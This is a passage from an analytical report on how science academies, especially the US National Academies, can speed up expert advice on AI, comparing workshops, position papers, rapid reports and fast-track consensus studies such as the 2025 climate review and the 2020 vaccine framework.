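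The task can also provide for updates. Bliss told ASU News that she favors continuous rapid assessments of AI alongside longer ones. The July break-ins would have been a good occasion for a first update. They raised the narrow question of what an organization should do differently if the intruder may be somebody else's AI test, and three authors already knew how to approach it.

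## Using workshops, standing committees and short position papers

Workshops save time because speakers, unlike the experts who write a rapid expert consultation, do not have to agree on one text. However, an official who wants to cite the result can cite only individual speakers. Standing committees and position papers save time in other ways, and officials can misread their authority just as easily.

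### How workshop proceedings are made

A planning committee chooses a workshop's topics and speakers but is not responsible for the published record, which a rapporteur writes. In their plan for a 2024 workshop series on AI risk, the National Academies said they would select a rapporteur from outside the planning committee, which meant that the people who chose the speakers would not also decide how to summarize them.

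The National Academies publish workshop records as book-length proceedings or as a "proceedings in brief" that covers only the main points. *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), the full proceedings from that series, has a chapter for each of its four sessions. *Artificial Intelligence for Sustainability* (2025), the proceedings in brief of a June 2025 workshop, has 12 pages.

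The short version also had a lighter review. Three outside experts reviewed the full proceedings on AI risk, and a computer scientist from another university oversaw the process. The sustainability summary had two reviewers, Michael Jacobs of IBM and Elena Naumova of Tufts University, both of whom had spoken at the workshop, and a staff member coordinated the review. Speakers are good at catching mistakes in their own remarks, but they are less likely to notice when a summary leaves out an objection to what they said.

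Neither version may state a consensus, because the participants never deliberate on a shared question or approve the text. At the sustainability workshop, for example, a participant raised the demand for synthetic data. Larry Megan, who works in food manufacturing, replied that manufacturers did not lack data but struggled to use it well. Andrés Naranjo, an industrial AI consultant, said that some fields had run out of data. The rapporteurs recorded both answers, whereas a consensus committee would have had to work out where each was right.

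### What an official could cite from one workshop

The economist Daron Acemoglu, who had also briefed the National Academies' committee on AI and work, gave the opening remarks at the sustainability workshop. He said that industry was overestimating how fast AI could be rolled out, and that the slower pace left time to steer it toward tools that help workers do new tasks. This was one prominent economist's view in June 2025, and a minister who quoted the first point as the National Academies' view to justify postponing spending on retraining would be misrepresenting it. The best models have improved a great deal since then, although that does not settle how quickly companies will adopt them.

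| Remark in the proceedings | Fair use | Misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu: models built for one field may save as much as a thousandfold in energy | Acemoglu suggested this at a 2025 workshop | The National Academies estimate a thousandfold saving |
| Erica Fuchs of Carnegie Mellon University: the United States could make many of today's chips, but would need 18 to 36 months to increase production | Fuchs gave this range at the workshop | A National Academies study found that it would take up to three years |
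| Shefali Mehta, the workshop's chair: several presenters talked about AI enhancing workers, not replacing them | The chair noted this as a theme | The workshop recommended AI that enhances workers |

The mistake in the last row is the easiest to make, because a chair's closing list of themes is one person's account of the day but looks like a set of conclusions.

Proceedings are often most useful as a guide to stronger sources. Fuchs described an assessment of critical technologies that researchers from 13 institutions had completed in a year. Its AI team found that AI could raise productivity and employment, but unevenly. The rapporteurs cite the assessment's 2023 report in a footnote, so an official can read and cite that instead. A staff member also mentioned a 2020 consensus study on teaching sustainability, whose recommendations the institution does endorse. The proceedings give no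 source for Acemoglu's energy figure, so anyone who wants to use it should ask him for one.

Mislabeling starts early, in places such as The Living Library, a website that collects policy research. Its listing *Artificial Intelligence for Sustainability* introduces the proceedings as a "Report by the National Academies" and their sustainability roundtable. The trade press treated the series on AI risk more carefully. TechTarget's *Humans in the loop won't prevent AI disasters, experts say* attributes the doubts to experts, but the line below the headline begins "National Academies workshops reveal skepticism", which a hurried reader could remember as a finding.

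### How long proceedings take

The sustainability workshop took place on June 4, 2025, and its summary was in the National Academies' online catalog by December 19, so publication took at most six and a half months. At the current rate, the time horizon of the best AI models would grow by a factor of about 3.5 over that period.

Full proceedings can take longer. The National Academies sessions on AI risk ended on July 2, 2024, and the bookseller Adlibris dates the published volume July 1, 2025. The original plan was for a proceedings in brief, so the decision to publish a book may explain some of the delay. The National Institute of Standards and Technology paid for the series to gather ideas for guidance on managing AI risks. Its staff could learn most of what they needed by attending, but everyone else had to watch the sessions or wait for the book.

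News stories fill part of the gap. On March 30, 2026, the National Academies held a workshop on AI, education and technology careers that more than 500 people watched online. Five weeks later, they published Frueh (2026), *Navigating the Turbulent Future of AI and Work*. Frueh reports that Bryan Twarek of the Computer Science Teachers Association cited a survey in which 81% of teachers considered AI foundational but only 42% felt prepared to teach it. A school official could follow up on that figure in May, while the full summary was not due until the summer. But a news story is a staff writer's selection of quotations and has even less standing than the proceedings.

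Workshops can also avoid the wait for a new contract. Many take place under roundtables, which are standing groups with continuing funding, and an endowment supported the sustainability workshop. The National Academies list 24 sponsors for an October 2025 workshop on AI in genomics, including several federal health institutes and the genetics companies Illumina, 23andMe and Myriad Genetics. Such companies have a stake in how doctors use AI to interpret genetic tests. This matters less in a discussion than in formal advice, but a reader should check the sponsor list before relying on what the speakers emphasized.

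### Standing committees

An institution recruits the members of a standing committee and examines their conflicts of interest before a question arrives, so a new request can go straight to people who know the subject and each other. This arrangement let the COVID-19 committee of 2020 answer one question after another.

One drawback of this arrangement is that a group chosen to cover a broad field may lack the specialist a particular question needs. Members' interests also change, especially in AI, where an academic can join a company between one question and the next. Each document still needs its own authors and review, so the arrangement mainly spares the institution the search for members.

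The National Academies are planning a *Standing Committee on Use of AI in Science*, which is to hold public sessions on research integrity, transparency, authorship and peer review. In late 2026 its status was still "In formation", as in September, and the National Academies had named five staff but no members. The label may be out of date, since the National Academies' page for the workshop *AI Infrastructure to Accelerate AI Convergence and Catalyze U.S. Scientific Innovation* also carries it, even though the workshop took place in June 2025. But until the National Academies publish the members' names, outsiders cannot judge whether the committee is balanced, and officials cannot count on it for quick advice.

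The AI committee has a fixed agenda, unlike the COVID-19 committee, which took urgent questions from government. The agenda includes how to assign credit when an AI system contributes to a discovery and how much AI use a peer reviewer should disclose. These questions matter to journals, universities and research funders, but a security agency with a question about a new model would need a different group. The institution funds the committee with its own money, so slow agency contracting cannot explain the wait.

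A small group of experts, selected by the National Academies, will write issue papers that draw partly on the public sessions. An issue paper has named authors, who can add their own analysis, whereas a rapporteur can only record what speakers said. The National Academies' project on protecting AI systems from attack, *Toward a Research Agenda for Securing Artificial Intelligence*, also uses issue papers, whose authors are to draw on a public discussion and identify gaps in research. *Securing AI Systems* (D'Amico, 2026) describes a two-day meeting on the subject that April, with speakers from Microsoft, Meta and Qualcomm. The National Academies' standard front matter does not define issue papers, so an official should cite one by its authors' names and ask how the institution reviewed it.

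### The 2024 statement in PNAS

*Protecting scientific integrity in an age of generative AI* (Blau, Cerf and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known position paper on AI from this circle. It is a three-page editorial in *PNAS*, the National Academy of Sciences' journal, and no government asked for it. According to Jamieson, Mazza and Kearney's *Overview and Context*, the academy's president, Marcia McNutt, and the heads of two Annenberg programs invited just over two dozen experts in the summer of 2023. The group met online on November 29 and 30 and in California from February 8 to 10, 2024, and the editorial appeared on May 21.

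That was just under six months after the first meeting, or roughly nine to twelve months after the invitations. The committee on AI in the life sciences went from its sponsors' briefing to a full consensus report in less than nine months, so a short text is not always much faster to produce. The group had commissioned background papers on subjects such as AI governance and the history of earlier technologies, and two dozen senior people had to find three days when they could all meet. More work went into the editorial than its three pages suggest, but most of the supporting argument is in the background papers.

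The authors set out five principles for research that uses AI:

- Scientists should disclose which AI tools and settings they used, and credit human and AI contributions separately.
- They are accountable for checking what AI produces.
- They should mark AI-generated data so that nobody mistakes it for observations of the real world.
- Scientists and model developers should consider ethics and equity, including who has access to the tools.
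- The research community should keep monitoring the effects of AI and involve the public.

The authors also ask developers to keep long-term archives of their models so that other scientists can repeat a study. They oppose using AI in peer review, promotion or funding decisions without careful human oversight.

The principles don't depend on a particular model. Jamieson and colleagues note that OpenAI announced a model that could "reason" just as their book about the project was going to press. The announcement dated the book's account of AI, but the principles still applied. The principles are less helpful on how to comply. A biologist can check a paragraph from a chatbot by reading it, but can't easily check every step of several days' work by an AI system. Jamieson and colleagues call for "appropriate methods" of validation and leave each field to decide what those are. Three pages would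 not have been enough to settle that for every science, and a university that adopts the principles will have to write the detailed rules itself.

The editorial has less institutional authority than its origins suggest. McNutt and Gerald Haug, president of the German academy Leopoldina, were among the 24 authors, but the editorial states only its signatories' views. The National Academies' own news release, *Human Accountability and Responsibility Needed to Protect Scientific Integrity* (Korsen, 2024), correctly attributes the advice to the authors. The University of California's repository labels its copy "Peer reviewed", but *PNAS* published it as an editorial, and the text contains no record of a review.

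Nine of the 24 authors declared competing interests. Vinton Cerf worked at Google, and Mary Gray and Eric Horvitz worked at Microsoft. Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, owned shares in Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Holdings like these could have kept Mitchell off a consensus committee. The editorial asks model developers to do things that might put them at a disadvantage, such as publishing details of their training data, so it isn't obviously a statement of the industry's interests. But readers must judge this without the checks that a consensus study provides.

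The editorial's most concrete proposal was for the National Academies to create a "nimble" Strategic Council on the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Science, which would issue regularly updated guidance. The planned standing committee covers much of the same ground, though the National Academies do not describe it as a response to the proposal. Thirty months after the editorial, they still had not published the committee's membership. Regularly updated guidance is the right remedy for advice that goes out of date, but setting up the body to provide it has already taken longer than an average consensus study.

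### Australia's rapid report to government

Australia's academies worked much faster because they were responding to a minister's request. In February 2023, the industry and science minister, Ed Husic, requested a report on generative AI through the National Science and Technology Council. The Australian Council of Learned Academies (ACOLA) convened experts from the academies of science, humanities, and technology and engineering. Their report, Bell, Burgess and colleagues (2023), *Rapid Response Information Report*, reached the government in March.

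The paper mentions Baidu's release of its Ernie chatbot on March 16, so the work took at least 16 days and at most about eight weeks, and the newest evidence was no more than about two weeks old on delivery. The paper also includes GPT-4, which OpenAI had released on March 14.

Bell and colleagues worked quickly without leaving out review. They had four lead authors, 24 expert contributors and seven peer reviewers, only two fewer reviewers than the study of AI and work. Dividing the subject among so many contributors probably saved time, but the reviewers must have worked quickly and had little chance to ask for new analysis.

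The minister's first question was about opportunities and risks over the next two, five and ten years. ACOLA answered that it was "almost impossible to accurately forecast opportunities over the next decade", citing the speed of innovation, the amount of investment and the lack of technical information from companies. It was more definite about the near term, when it expected effects on banking, public services, education and the creative industries. It also warned that a few companies in a few countries controlled most of the technology. A longer study might have explained the uncertainty better, but probably could not have removed it.

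The second question was what other advanced economies had done about AI since the launch of ChatGPT. This suits a rapid report because experts can collect existing strategies without agreeing on which is best. The summary then leaves it to government to determine whether Australia has enough computing power and skilled people, and whether its regulation is suitable. A minister could use the report to decide what to investigate next, but would find little in it to justify a particular law.

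The page for *Generative AI* (2023) at ATSE, Australia's technology and engineering academy, gives the public release date as June 1. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research center on automated decision-making, reported that the Chief Scientist's office had released the text. The government therefore had the report for at least two months before the public could read it, whereas the National Academies give sponsors no more than 24 hours of advance access. Early delivery let Australian officials use the findings while they were fresh, but it also gave them time to prepare a response before critics could examine the text. A government that wants both speed and public trust could agree at the start on a shorter gap, such as two weeks.

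### Joint statements

A joint statement has the institutional backing of several academies, which the *PNAS* editorial does not. The science academies of the G7 countries, including the two that McNutt and Haug led, issued one on AI and society in 2024. The format shows officials that academies in several countries agree. But seven academies that advise governments with different laws have to accept every sentence, and the text has to be short enough for leaders to read before a summit. These constraints favor broad principles, such as safety and international cooperation, and leave little room to say which national office should test new models, how much it should spend or what the academies disagree about.

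Academies can also work together without taking a joint position. The National Academy of Sciences' *2024 US UK Forum on Science in the Age of AI* (2025) summarizes a meeting session by session, beginning with a short history of AI by Jeannette Wing of Columbia University, another of the *PNAS* authors. The summary can include detail that a joint statement would leave out, but it records a discussion, so its contents should not be attributed to either country's academy as policy.

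### The formats compared

The times below come from individual cases and are measured from different starting points, so they are only a rough guide. The table includes fast-track studies, which still have a committee and a review but finish in weeks or a few months.

| Format | Elapsed time | Authority | Permitted content | Typical misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus study | 18 months on average from the contract; 47 from the law for AI and work | The committee and the institution | Findings and usually recommendations | Treating "currently" as today |
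| Fast-track study | Weeks to a few months | The committee and the institution | Findings and usually recommendations, on a limited question | Assuming it covers as much as a full study |
| Rapid expert consultation | Days in March 2020; at least 10 weeks for cybersecurity in 2026 | The named authors; shared with the institution in 2020 | A summary of evidence, without policy recommendations | Citing it as the academy's recommendation |
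| Proceedings in brief | At most six and a half months after the June 2025 workshop | Each speaker | A short record of the main remarks | Quoting one speaker as the academy's view |
| Full proceedings | About a year after the 2024 sessions on AI risk | Each speaker | A detailed record of the sessions | Presenting a repeated theme as a consensus |
| Standing committee | Days once it is in place; the one on AI in science has no published members | Depends on the document it helps produce | Discussions, and questions for separate documents | Counting on its advice before it has members |
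| Issue paper | No completed AI example yet | The named authors | Analysis, good practice and research gaps | Assuming it has the standing of a consensus study |
| Position paper by individuals | Just under six months from first meeting to *PNAS* editorial | The people who sign it | Arguments and recommendations | Calling it academy policy because a president signed |
| Rapid report for government | Two to eight weeks in Australia | The lead authors, convened by the academies | Answers to the government's questions | Using a first survey to justify a detailed law |
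| Joint statement | Set by the event it is written for, such as a summit | Every academy that signs | Principles that all of them accept | Reading agreement on principles as agreement on a specific policy |

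## Running a full consensus study in weeks

The National Academies announced a study of greenhouse gases on August 7, 2025, and released the report 41 days later. It was a full consensus study, with a committee of 16, outside review and conclusions issued in the institution's name. At the current rate, the time horizon of the best AI models grows by only about 30% in 41 days, so a report on AI produced this quickly would describe models that people were still using. Whether an academy could study AI as quickly depends on what made the climate study fast.

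### The 41-day climate study

In 2009 the EPA found that greenhouse gas emissions endanger public health and welfare, which gave it the legal basis to limit emissions from cars. In July 2025 the agency proposed to withdraw this "endangerment finding". It cited a report by five researchers the energy secretary had chosen, all skeptical of mainstream climate assessments. The public had until September 22 to comment, and the National Academies wanted to publish before then.

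| Date in 2025 | Event | Days from the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| July 29 | The EPA announces its proposal | −9 |
| July 31 | The academy's president asks a donor about using an endowment | −7 |
| August 7 | Staff request funding, and the academy announces the study | 0 |
| August 20 and 25–26 | Closed virtual meetings | 13 and 18–19 |
| September 11 | Deadline for public comments on the committee's members | 35 |
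| September 17 | Release | 41 |
| September 22 | The EPA's deadline for comments | 46 |

Faster funding accounted for most of the time saved. It took about a week, instead of the six to nine months that procurement often takes. According to the National Academies' project page, the money came from two of the academy's endowments, so there was no sponsor to negotiate a contract or statement of task with. By the day of the announcement, the academy had also chosen a chair, the molecular biologist Shirley Tilghman, a former president of Princeton University.

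Other scientists had already done much of the committee's work. The National Academies' *Effects of Human-Caused Greenhouse Gas Emissions on U.S. Climate, Health, and Welfare* (2025) explains in its introduction that the committee started from the technical document behind the EPA's 2009 finding and asked what had changed since. The committee focused on the topics in that document's executive summary and drew on later assessments by large teams of scientists where they existed.

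The committee saved time by asking for evidence in writing, and received more than 200 comments. It also narrowed the question, leaving out whether the EPA had the legal authority to regulate greenhouse gases, whether carmakers could cut emissions and what regulation would cost. Its task called for conclusions, not recommendations, so members did not have to agree on a policy.

The institution kept its outside review, with more than a dozen reviewers, and its rules on conflicts of interest. It disclosed that two members, Arthur Lee and John Wall, owned shares in oil companies, and explained why it needed their experience of the oil and car industries. The report still ran to 137 pages, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Science Panel Says Greenhouse Gas Dangers ‘Beyond Dispute’* (2025). The committee concluded that the 2009 finding was accurate and that the evidence for it had grown stronger.

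### The objections and the replies

The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2025), a think tank that favors less regulation, argued in August that the academy could not meet its deadline properly. The public could comment on the proposed members until September 11. The academy would then have to consider those comments, and the committee would have to write the report and get it through review, all by September 22. The institute suspected that the provisional committee was already writing.

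It was probably right, since the closed meetings took place in August. The National Academies' 2005 guide allows a provisional committee to meet before its formal approval, so an early start was not unusual. But the comment period ended six days before the release, when a new member could have changed very little. A fast-track study should take comments on its members in the first week, before they have drafted much.

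Critics also objected that no agency had asked for the study. Inside Climate News' *National Academies Will Review Endangerment Finding Science* called the self-funding a departure from the academies' usual practice. The George W. Bush administration, by contrast, had requested the academies' 2001 review of climate science. Zhang (2025), in *National Academies Report Affirms Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding*, reported the academies' replies: the Clean Air Act requires the EPA to consider their input, the endowments protected the study's independence, and the EPA's deadline determined the schedule. The first reply gives the EPA a reason to read the report, but doesn't show that anyone requested it. Self-funding freed the academies from a sponsor's wishes, but also meant that they alone had decided to enter a political dispute.

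Representative James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, began an investigation two weeks before the release and called the study a "blatant partisan act". The academies later gave the committee nearly 1,500 pages of records, which Comer (2026) used to argue that the academy had decided on the result in advance.

Comer wrongly attributes the phrase "beyond scientific dispute" to the press release that announced the review. The phrase comes from the September release about the results. The August announcement, *National Academies Launch Fast-Track Review of Latest Evidence* (Lowry, 2025), promised that any conclusions would describe areas of disagreement.

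Other documents are more awkward for the academy. Before the committee existed, Marcia McNutt, then president of the National Academy of Sciences, told the donor Carol Cicerone that the EPA was relying on "a very biased report from a handful of climate deniers". Cicerone replied in support of a report on "the continuing need for CO2 reduction", which assumed the answer before the study began. Neither wrote the study, but the academy's president normally approves committee members.

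The academies also kept the climate scientist Inez Fung off the committee because of potential bias, then used Fung as a reviewer. A reviewer's bias matters less than a member's because reviewers cannot make a committee change its text. But the academies have withheld the minutes of the closed meetings and the documents that might explain the decision, saying that these are confidential deliberations protected by the First Amendment.

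Some evidence weighs against the charge that the committee was biased. Harvey and Waldman (2025) noted in *National Academies backstops endangerment finding, risking feud with Trump* that the committee included a former consultant to oil and gas companies, and that one reviewer had led the federal weather and ocean agency during Trump's first term. McNutt told them the charge was "a little ludicrous" given how the energy secretary had chosen the five people who wrote the rival report. A federal judge had just criticized the Department of Energy for preparing that report in secret. The comparison favors the academy, but it doesn't answer the questions about Fung.

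In April 2026, House Republicans objected to the study's compressed timeline, its private funding and the academies' exemption from most of the Federal Advisory Committee Act in the House Science Committee's *SST Leaders Request Information from NASEM on Greenhouse Gas Study*. The exemption matters more for a study like this one, because even the act's conditions for academy advice appear not to cover work that an academy funds itself. The public therefore has to rely on the academy's own rules.

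The best defense of the speed came from RealClimate, a blog written by climate scientists. Its post *Lil’ NAS Express* (2025) argued that the conclusion was unsurprising because there was so much more evidence than in 2009. For example, satellites had recorded ice loss for more than two decades instead of a few years. The remaining disagreements were mostly about details. If so, more months of meetings would probably not have changed the committee's main conclusion.

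The EPA repealed the finding anyway in February 2026. However, Chemnick (2026), in *EPA yanks attacks on climate science from endangerment repeal*, reported that the agency had deleted the sections disputing climate science and relied on legal arguments. E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback* called the academies' report the most powerful critique the EPA had received. The report may well have influenced the deletion, but so may the legal trouble over the Department of Energy's report. The repeal rested largely on the EPA's legal authority, which the committee had left out of its study.

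### The 2020 study of vaccine allocation

The second case had a sponsor and a harder scientific problem. In the summer of 2020, the National Institutes of Health and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked the National Academies who should receive a COVID-19 vaccine first. The Academies announced the study on July 21, and the committee first met on July 24. The committee published a discussion draft on September 1 and the final report on October 2, 73 days after the announcement. The contract number appears to include the year 2018, which suggests that the agencies used an existing agreement and avoided most of the usual procurement.

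The 18-member committee for the National Academies' *Framework for Equitable Allocation of COVID-19 Vaccine* (2020) agreed on its recommendations in eight virtual meetings, before any vaccine had completed its trials. In the preface, its co-chairs admitted that they did not know how well a vaccine would protect the very old, how long protection would last or whether rare side effects would appear.

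They could do so because the question was how to set priorities. The committee could learn from earlier plans, including those for the 2009 flu pandemic and the West African Ebola epidemic. *National Academies Release Draft Framework for Equitable Allocation of a COVID-19 Vaccine* (Korsen, 2020) lists the committee's four criteria: a person's risk of catching the virus, of becoming severely ill or dying, of passing it on, and of leaving others without an essential service. The committee used these criteria to divide the population into phases, beginning with health workers and first responders, who make up about 5% of the population. It also worked through scenarios, such as a vaccine that needed two doses. New trial results could change who belonged in a phase, but the criteria would still be useful.

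States used the framework selectively. *Ensuring Equitable COVID-19 Vaccine Allocation in New Hampshire* describes how that state's advisory board first adopted all four criteria, then reduced them to the risk of illness and death after officials reviewed the plan. The committee had also recommended special efforts to reach disadvantaged areas, which states could identify with a statistical index. Srivastava, Schmidt and colleagues (2022) found in *Disadvantage Indices Deployed to Promote Equitable Allocation of COVID-19 Vaccines* that 37 states were using such indices in some way by the end of March 2021. States also had other advice, so their choices cannot be credited to the committee alone.

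### Whether AI meets the same conditions

The two studies shared several advantages, but the science behind them was at very different stages. The table compares them with a typical study of frontier AI.

| Condition | Climate, 2025 | Vaccines, 2020 | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mature literature | Decades of observations | Thin on the vaccines, better on setting priorities | Young, with many results first published as preprints |
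| Earlier assessments | The EPA's 2009 document and later reviews | Plans for flu and Ebola | A few reports, partly out of date |
| Fixed decision date | September 22 | The first approval of a vaccine, date unknown | Depends on the question |
| Ready funds | Two endowments | A federal contract | Possible through the rapid-response fund |
| Available experts | A large academic field | Many, in an emergency | A smaller group, often with company ties |

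The literature is the biggest obstacle. A climate committee can rely on papers that journals have reviewed and other scientists have tested for years. AI researchers often release a preprint, and the model it describes may be obsolete before a journal publishes the paper. The phage study, for example, reached *Science* 11 months after the preprint, and a committee that waited for journals would have ignored it until then. If the committee accepts preprints, it has to check them itself, and a 41-day schedule doesn't leave time for that.

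An AI committee could follow the example of the climate committee, which gave direct observations more weight than computer models. It could give independent tests more weight than a developer's own claims, although companies hold much of the evidence.

AI experts also disagree about basic matters, such as whether a model's benchmark performance predicts how useful it will be at work. METR's measurements and Naam's estimates from company data differ by a factor of more than 30. Two more weeks of meetings would not settle that difference, and with a deadline approaching, members might accept a vague sentence that each of them understands differently. It would be better to publish the competing estimates and explain what evidence would decide between them, even if this makes the report less quotable.

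A decision date is easier to find. A public consultation on a rule has a closing date, and a legislature has to pass a budget. The release date of a new model is less suitable, because the company can change it without telling the academy. Money is also less of a problem now that the $20 million Needleman gift gives the National Academies a fund for rapid work. They could recruit enough AI experts for one urgent study, but they would have to check more financial ties in less time. Keeping a list of experts with up-to-date disclosures would help.

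### Questions that suit a fast study

Three questions about AI seem to meet most of these conditions:

- Should the National Academies' 2025 conclusions about AI and virus design change after the phage study? The earlier report provides a baseline, and the committee would have to examine only a limited number of new results. A government could set the date by planning a review of its screening rules.
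- Which hospitals, utilities and software makers should get early access to a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws? Anthropic made this choice itself when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview. It resembles the vaccine question, since a committee could agree on criteria, such as how many people depend on an organization and whether it can fix the flaws it finds, without knowing exactly how capable the next model will be.
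- What should a labor ministry measure about companies' use of AI, starting with next year's budget? The National Academies' study of AI and work covered much of the background, and the methods for surveying companies are well established.

Other important questions don't meet the conditions. Experts have no agreed method for predicting when AI could do most office jobs, so a fast committee would mainly average its members' opinions. The same is true of the probability that people lose control of AI, for which there is even less direct evidence. To judge whether a company's unreleased model is safe, a committee would need test results that outsiders may not have seen, and it would have to work to a release date that only the company controls.

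A sponsor can sometimes rewrite an unsuitable question. For example, "When will AI replace programmers?" could become "What published signs of replacement have appeared since November 2024, when the study of AI and work came out?" The answer would be less dramatic, but a committee could defend it. The sponsor should still say that the larger question remains unanswered, or officials may read the narrower report as reassurance.

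### Fewer staff to do the work

Fast studies depend on staff who can stop what they are doing to search the literature, organize meetings and help with drafts. When the climate study came out, the National Academies' leaders had already warned that they might lay off about 250 of 1,100 employees by the end of 2025. Zhang (2026), in *Report Shows National Academies Spending Drop as Trump Threatens Funding*, reports that the Academies' operating arm lost more than 50 federal contracts and cut its staff from 1,200 to 1,000.

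These figures have different starting points. Wadman (2025), in *National Academies, staggering from Trump cuts, on brink of dramatic downsizing*, reported more than 50 layoffs that had already happened when the larger cut was only a possibility. If the figure of 1,200 dates from before those layoffs, perhaps 100 jobs were cut after the warning, far fewer than 250. Either way, the institution lost about a sixth of its staff.

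The institution also merged most of the work of five divisions into two centers. The National Academies (2025) said this would make them more nimble and timely. Fewer divisions might make it easier to assemble a team from several fields, but nobody has published figures showing that studies now take less time. Spending on the operating arm's direct work, which includes staff pay and committee meetings, fell by 14% in 2025.

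An endowment only partly solves this problem. Randy Schekman, who chairs a current consensus study, told Zhang that staff shortages had also affected work funded mostly by private donors. A fast-track study on AI would therefore probably take staff from other studies, so a sponsor should ask who is free before agreeing on a date.

Political conflict adds to the uncertainty. *Trump Proposes Defunding National Academies* (Zhang, 2026) reports that in July 2026 President Trump ordered officials to consider cutting the National Academies off from federal funding. He objected to a climate chapter in a manual for judges, which the academy later withdrew, so the threat was not simply a response to the 41-day study. But it makes it harder for the Academies to take on another study that no one in government requested. For a study on AI, it would be worth waiting a few days for a request from an agency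 or from both parties in a congressional committee.

### Interim reports and scheduled updates

Officials can use an interim report while the committee finishes its work. The vaccine committee's discussion draft came out 31 days before the final report, and outside experts reviewed both. State officials could begin planning in September, with a clear warning that the details might change.

The public had only four days to comment on the draft, from September 1 to 4. The committee also held a listening session on September 2, but people without staff or free time had little chance to prepare. In the final report, the committee summarized the comments and listed the changes it had made in response (Korsen, 2020, *National Academies Release Framework for Equitable Allocation of a COVID-19 Vaccine*). This let readers judge whether the comments had mattered. An AI committee could likewise publish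 its criteria and definitions early and save its description of current models, which goes out of date fastest, for the final version.

Scheduled updates work best when each one answers the same questions as the last. The climate committee could work quickly partly because it had the 2009 document's topics to compare against. An AI committee could end its first report with ten numbered claims that are likely to change, and a smaller group could check them every six months. At the current rate, the time horizon of the best models would roughly triple between updates, compared with hundredfold growth during a two-year study.

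Each update would need its own review, and a small group might keep using the original list after other questions had become more important. The sponsor could reduce this risk by letting the group replace two or three claims each time, as long as it explained why.

### Using AI tools to save time

AI can search papers, sort public comments and write first drafts much faster than staff can. The National Academies Press allows such tools to assist scholarly review and authorship but not to replace them. Its principles require disclosure when generative AI contributes substantively to a publication. People must check the work, and qualified experts and publishing staff make the final decisions.

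The principles don't define a "substantive" contribution. An AI literature search that selects the 50 papers a committee reads could affect its conclusions more than an AI-written background paragraph. The committee should disclose both, and keep a record of the search instructions and rejected papers so reviewers can look for gaps.

Checking may be a better use of AI than drafting. A model could compare every statement about a current product with the company's latest announcements on the day before sign-off. This check would probably have caught the reference to the closed ChatGPT plugin marketplace in the report on AI and work. When researchers publish their code and data, a model could also rerun a preprint's analysis overnight, and a committee member could then examine any differences. This would ease the problem of unreviewed evidence, though a badly designed experiment can give a misleading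 answer even when a model reruns it perfectly.

The tools will not shorten every step. Members still have to argue about what the evidence means, and staff have to investigate conflicts of interest. Staff should also keep confidential drafts and reviewers' comments out of public chatbots. A committee studying AI may be assessing the company that makes its search tool. It could run important searches on models from two competing companies and have a person examine the papers that only one model found.

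## Deciding whether an academy is the right body to ask

Even an academy that can finish a study in weeks may be the wrong body for a particular question. Several other bodies now assess frontier AI, some once a year and some around the release of many new models. There are roughly three views on how to divide the work. The first is that academies should protect the full study process, because their authority comes from it. The second is that they should do most of their AI work in rapid formats. The third is that bodies designed for speed should track frontier AI, while academies take the questions that change slowly.

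### The case for the full process

Neil Shubin, an evolutionary biologist, became president of the National Academy of Sciences in July 2026. In *I Am an Unabashed Optimist About the Long-Term Future of Science*, an interview published that summer in Issues in Science and Technology, he called the process behind the National Academies' reports "truly a gold standard" because it tries to remove conflicts of interest and bias. He said that in a turbulent time for science, the institution should "double down on what we do well."

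Peter Blair told Congress in 2006 why studies take so long. Speaking for himself at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in 2019, he said that extensive outside review is essential to demonstrate that advice is independent, objective and current. Most readers of a technical report cannot check the work, so they rely on knowing that others have. Lawmakers are also short of disinterested advice. "Much of the information we receive comes from advocates selling their point of view," Representative Bart Gordon said at the 2006 hearing, according to the American Institute of Physics. An academy has less to offer if it drops the steps that set it apart from those advocates.

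Shubin said in the interview that questions such as how AI is changing scientific careers are "not one and done, where a committee makes a recommendation and we move on." This view is hard to reconcile with the institution's practice of not revising published reports.

The National Academies made their own case in September 2026, in Kearney's account of their AI work. It quotes Shubin as saying that they have "played a leading role in helping guide decision-makers" whenever a breakthrough technology has emerged. Kearney's main examples are the *PNAS* editorial, the studies of AI and work and of AI in the life sciences, and the consultation on cybersecurity. Only two of the four are consensus studies, so the National Academies already use a mix of formats.

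Kearney's list has less on frontier AI. Kearney begins with public worry about the newest models and how to govern them, but of the four items listed, only the cybersecurity consultation deals with models released in 2026, and none is a general assessment of how dangerous the newest models are. The consultation came out 15 months after the previous item, the life-sciences report. At the current rate, the time horizon of the best models grows almost twentyfold in that time. Kearney was choosing highlights, so the institution may have done other work in between, but an official who needed regular news of frontier AI would have had to look elsewhere.

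### The case for rapid formats

The argument for working mainly in rapid formats rests more on what officials ask for than on any prominent advocate. Even Nadya Bliss, who co-wrote the cybersecurity consultation, wants longer studies as well. The best evidence of demand is the National Academy of Public Administration's 2019 review, published by the House Science Committee. Its staff interviewed 127 people, including members of Congress, their aides and outside experts, and sorted the technical help that Congress wanted by time and length:

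| What Congress wanted | Time | Length | Nearest academy format |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quick answer | One hour to three weeks | 1–5 pages | None in normal times |
| A short report with options | 1–12 months | 3–20 pages | Rapid expert consultation or fast-track study |
| A scan of emerging technologies | 6–18 months | 20–60 pages | No close match |
| A full technology assessment | 12–24 months | 50–200 pages | Consensus study |

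The first three columns come from the review. Demand was highest for quick answers, introductions to experts and personal consultation. The reviewers called consensus studies the gold standard, but wrote that the National Academies seldom did quick work and that contracting for a study could take up to a year. They published their first rapid expert consultation four months after the review, so the criticism is now partly out of date.

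However, different parts of Congress wanted different things. Individual offices mostly needed facts for a speech, a vote or a reply to a constituent. The committees that write major laws, such as Commerce, Judiciary and Armed Services, had a high demand for detailed studies. An academy that gave up long studies would disappoint the people most likely to turn its advice into legislation.

It would also compete with the Congressional Research Service, which handled 62,769 confidential requests in fiscal year 2018 with about 600 staff. Academy volunteers with other jobs cannot handle that many requests. They have a better chance with short reports that take a few months, where outside review is still possible and Congress's own staff may lack the expertise.

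### The case for dividing the work

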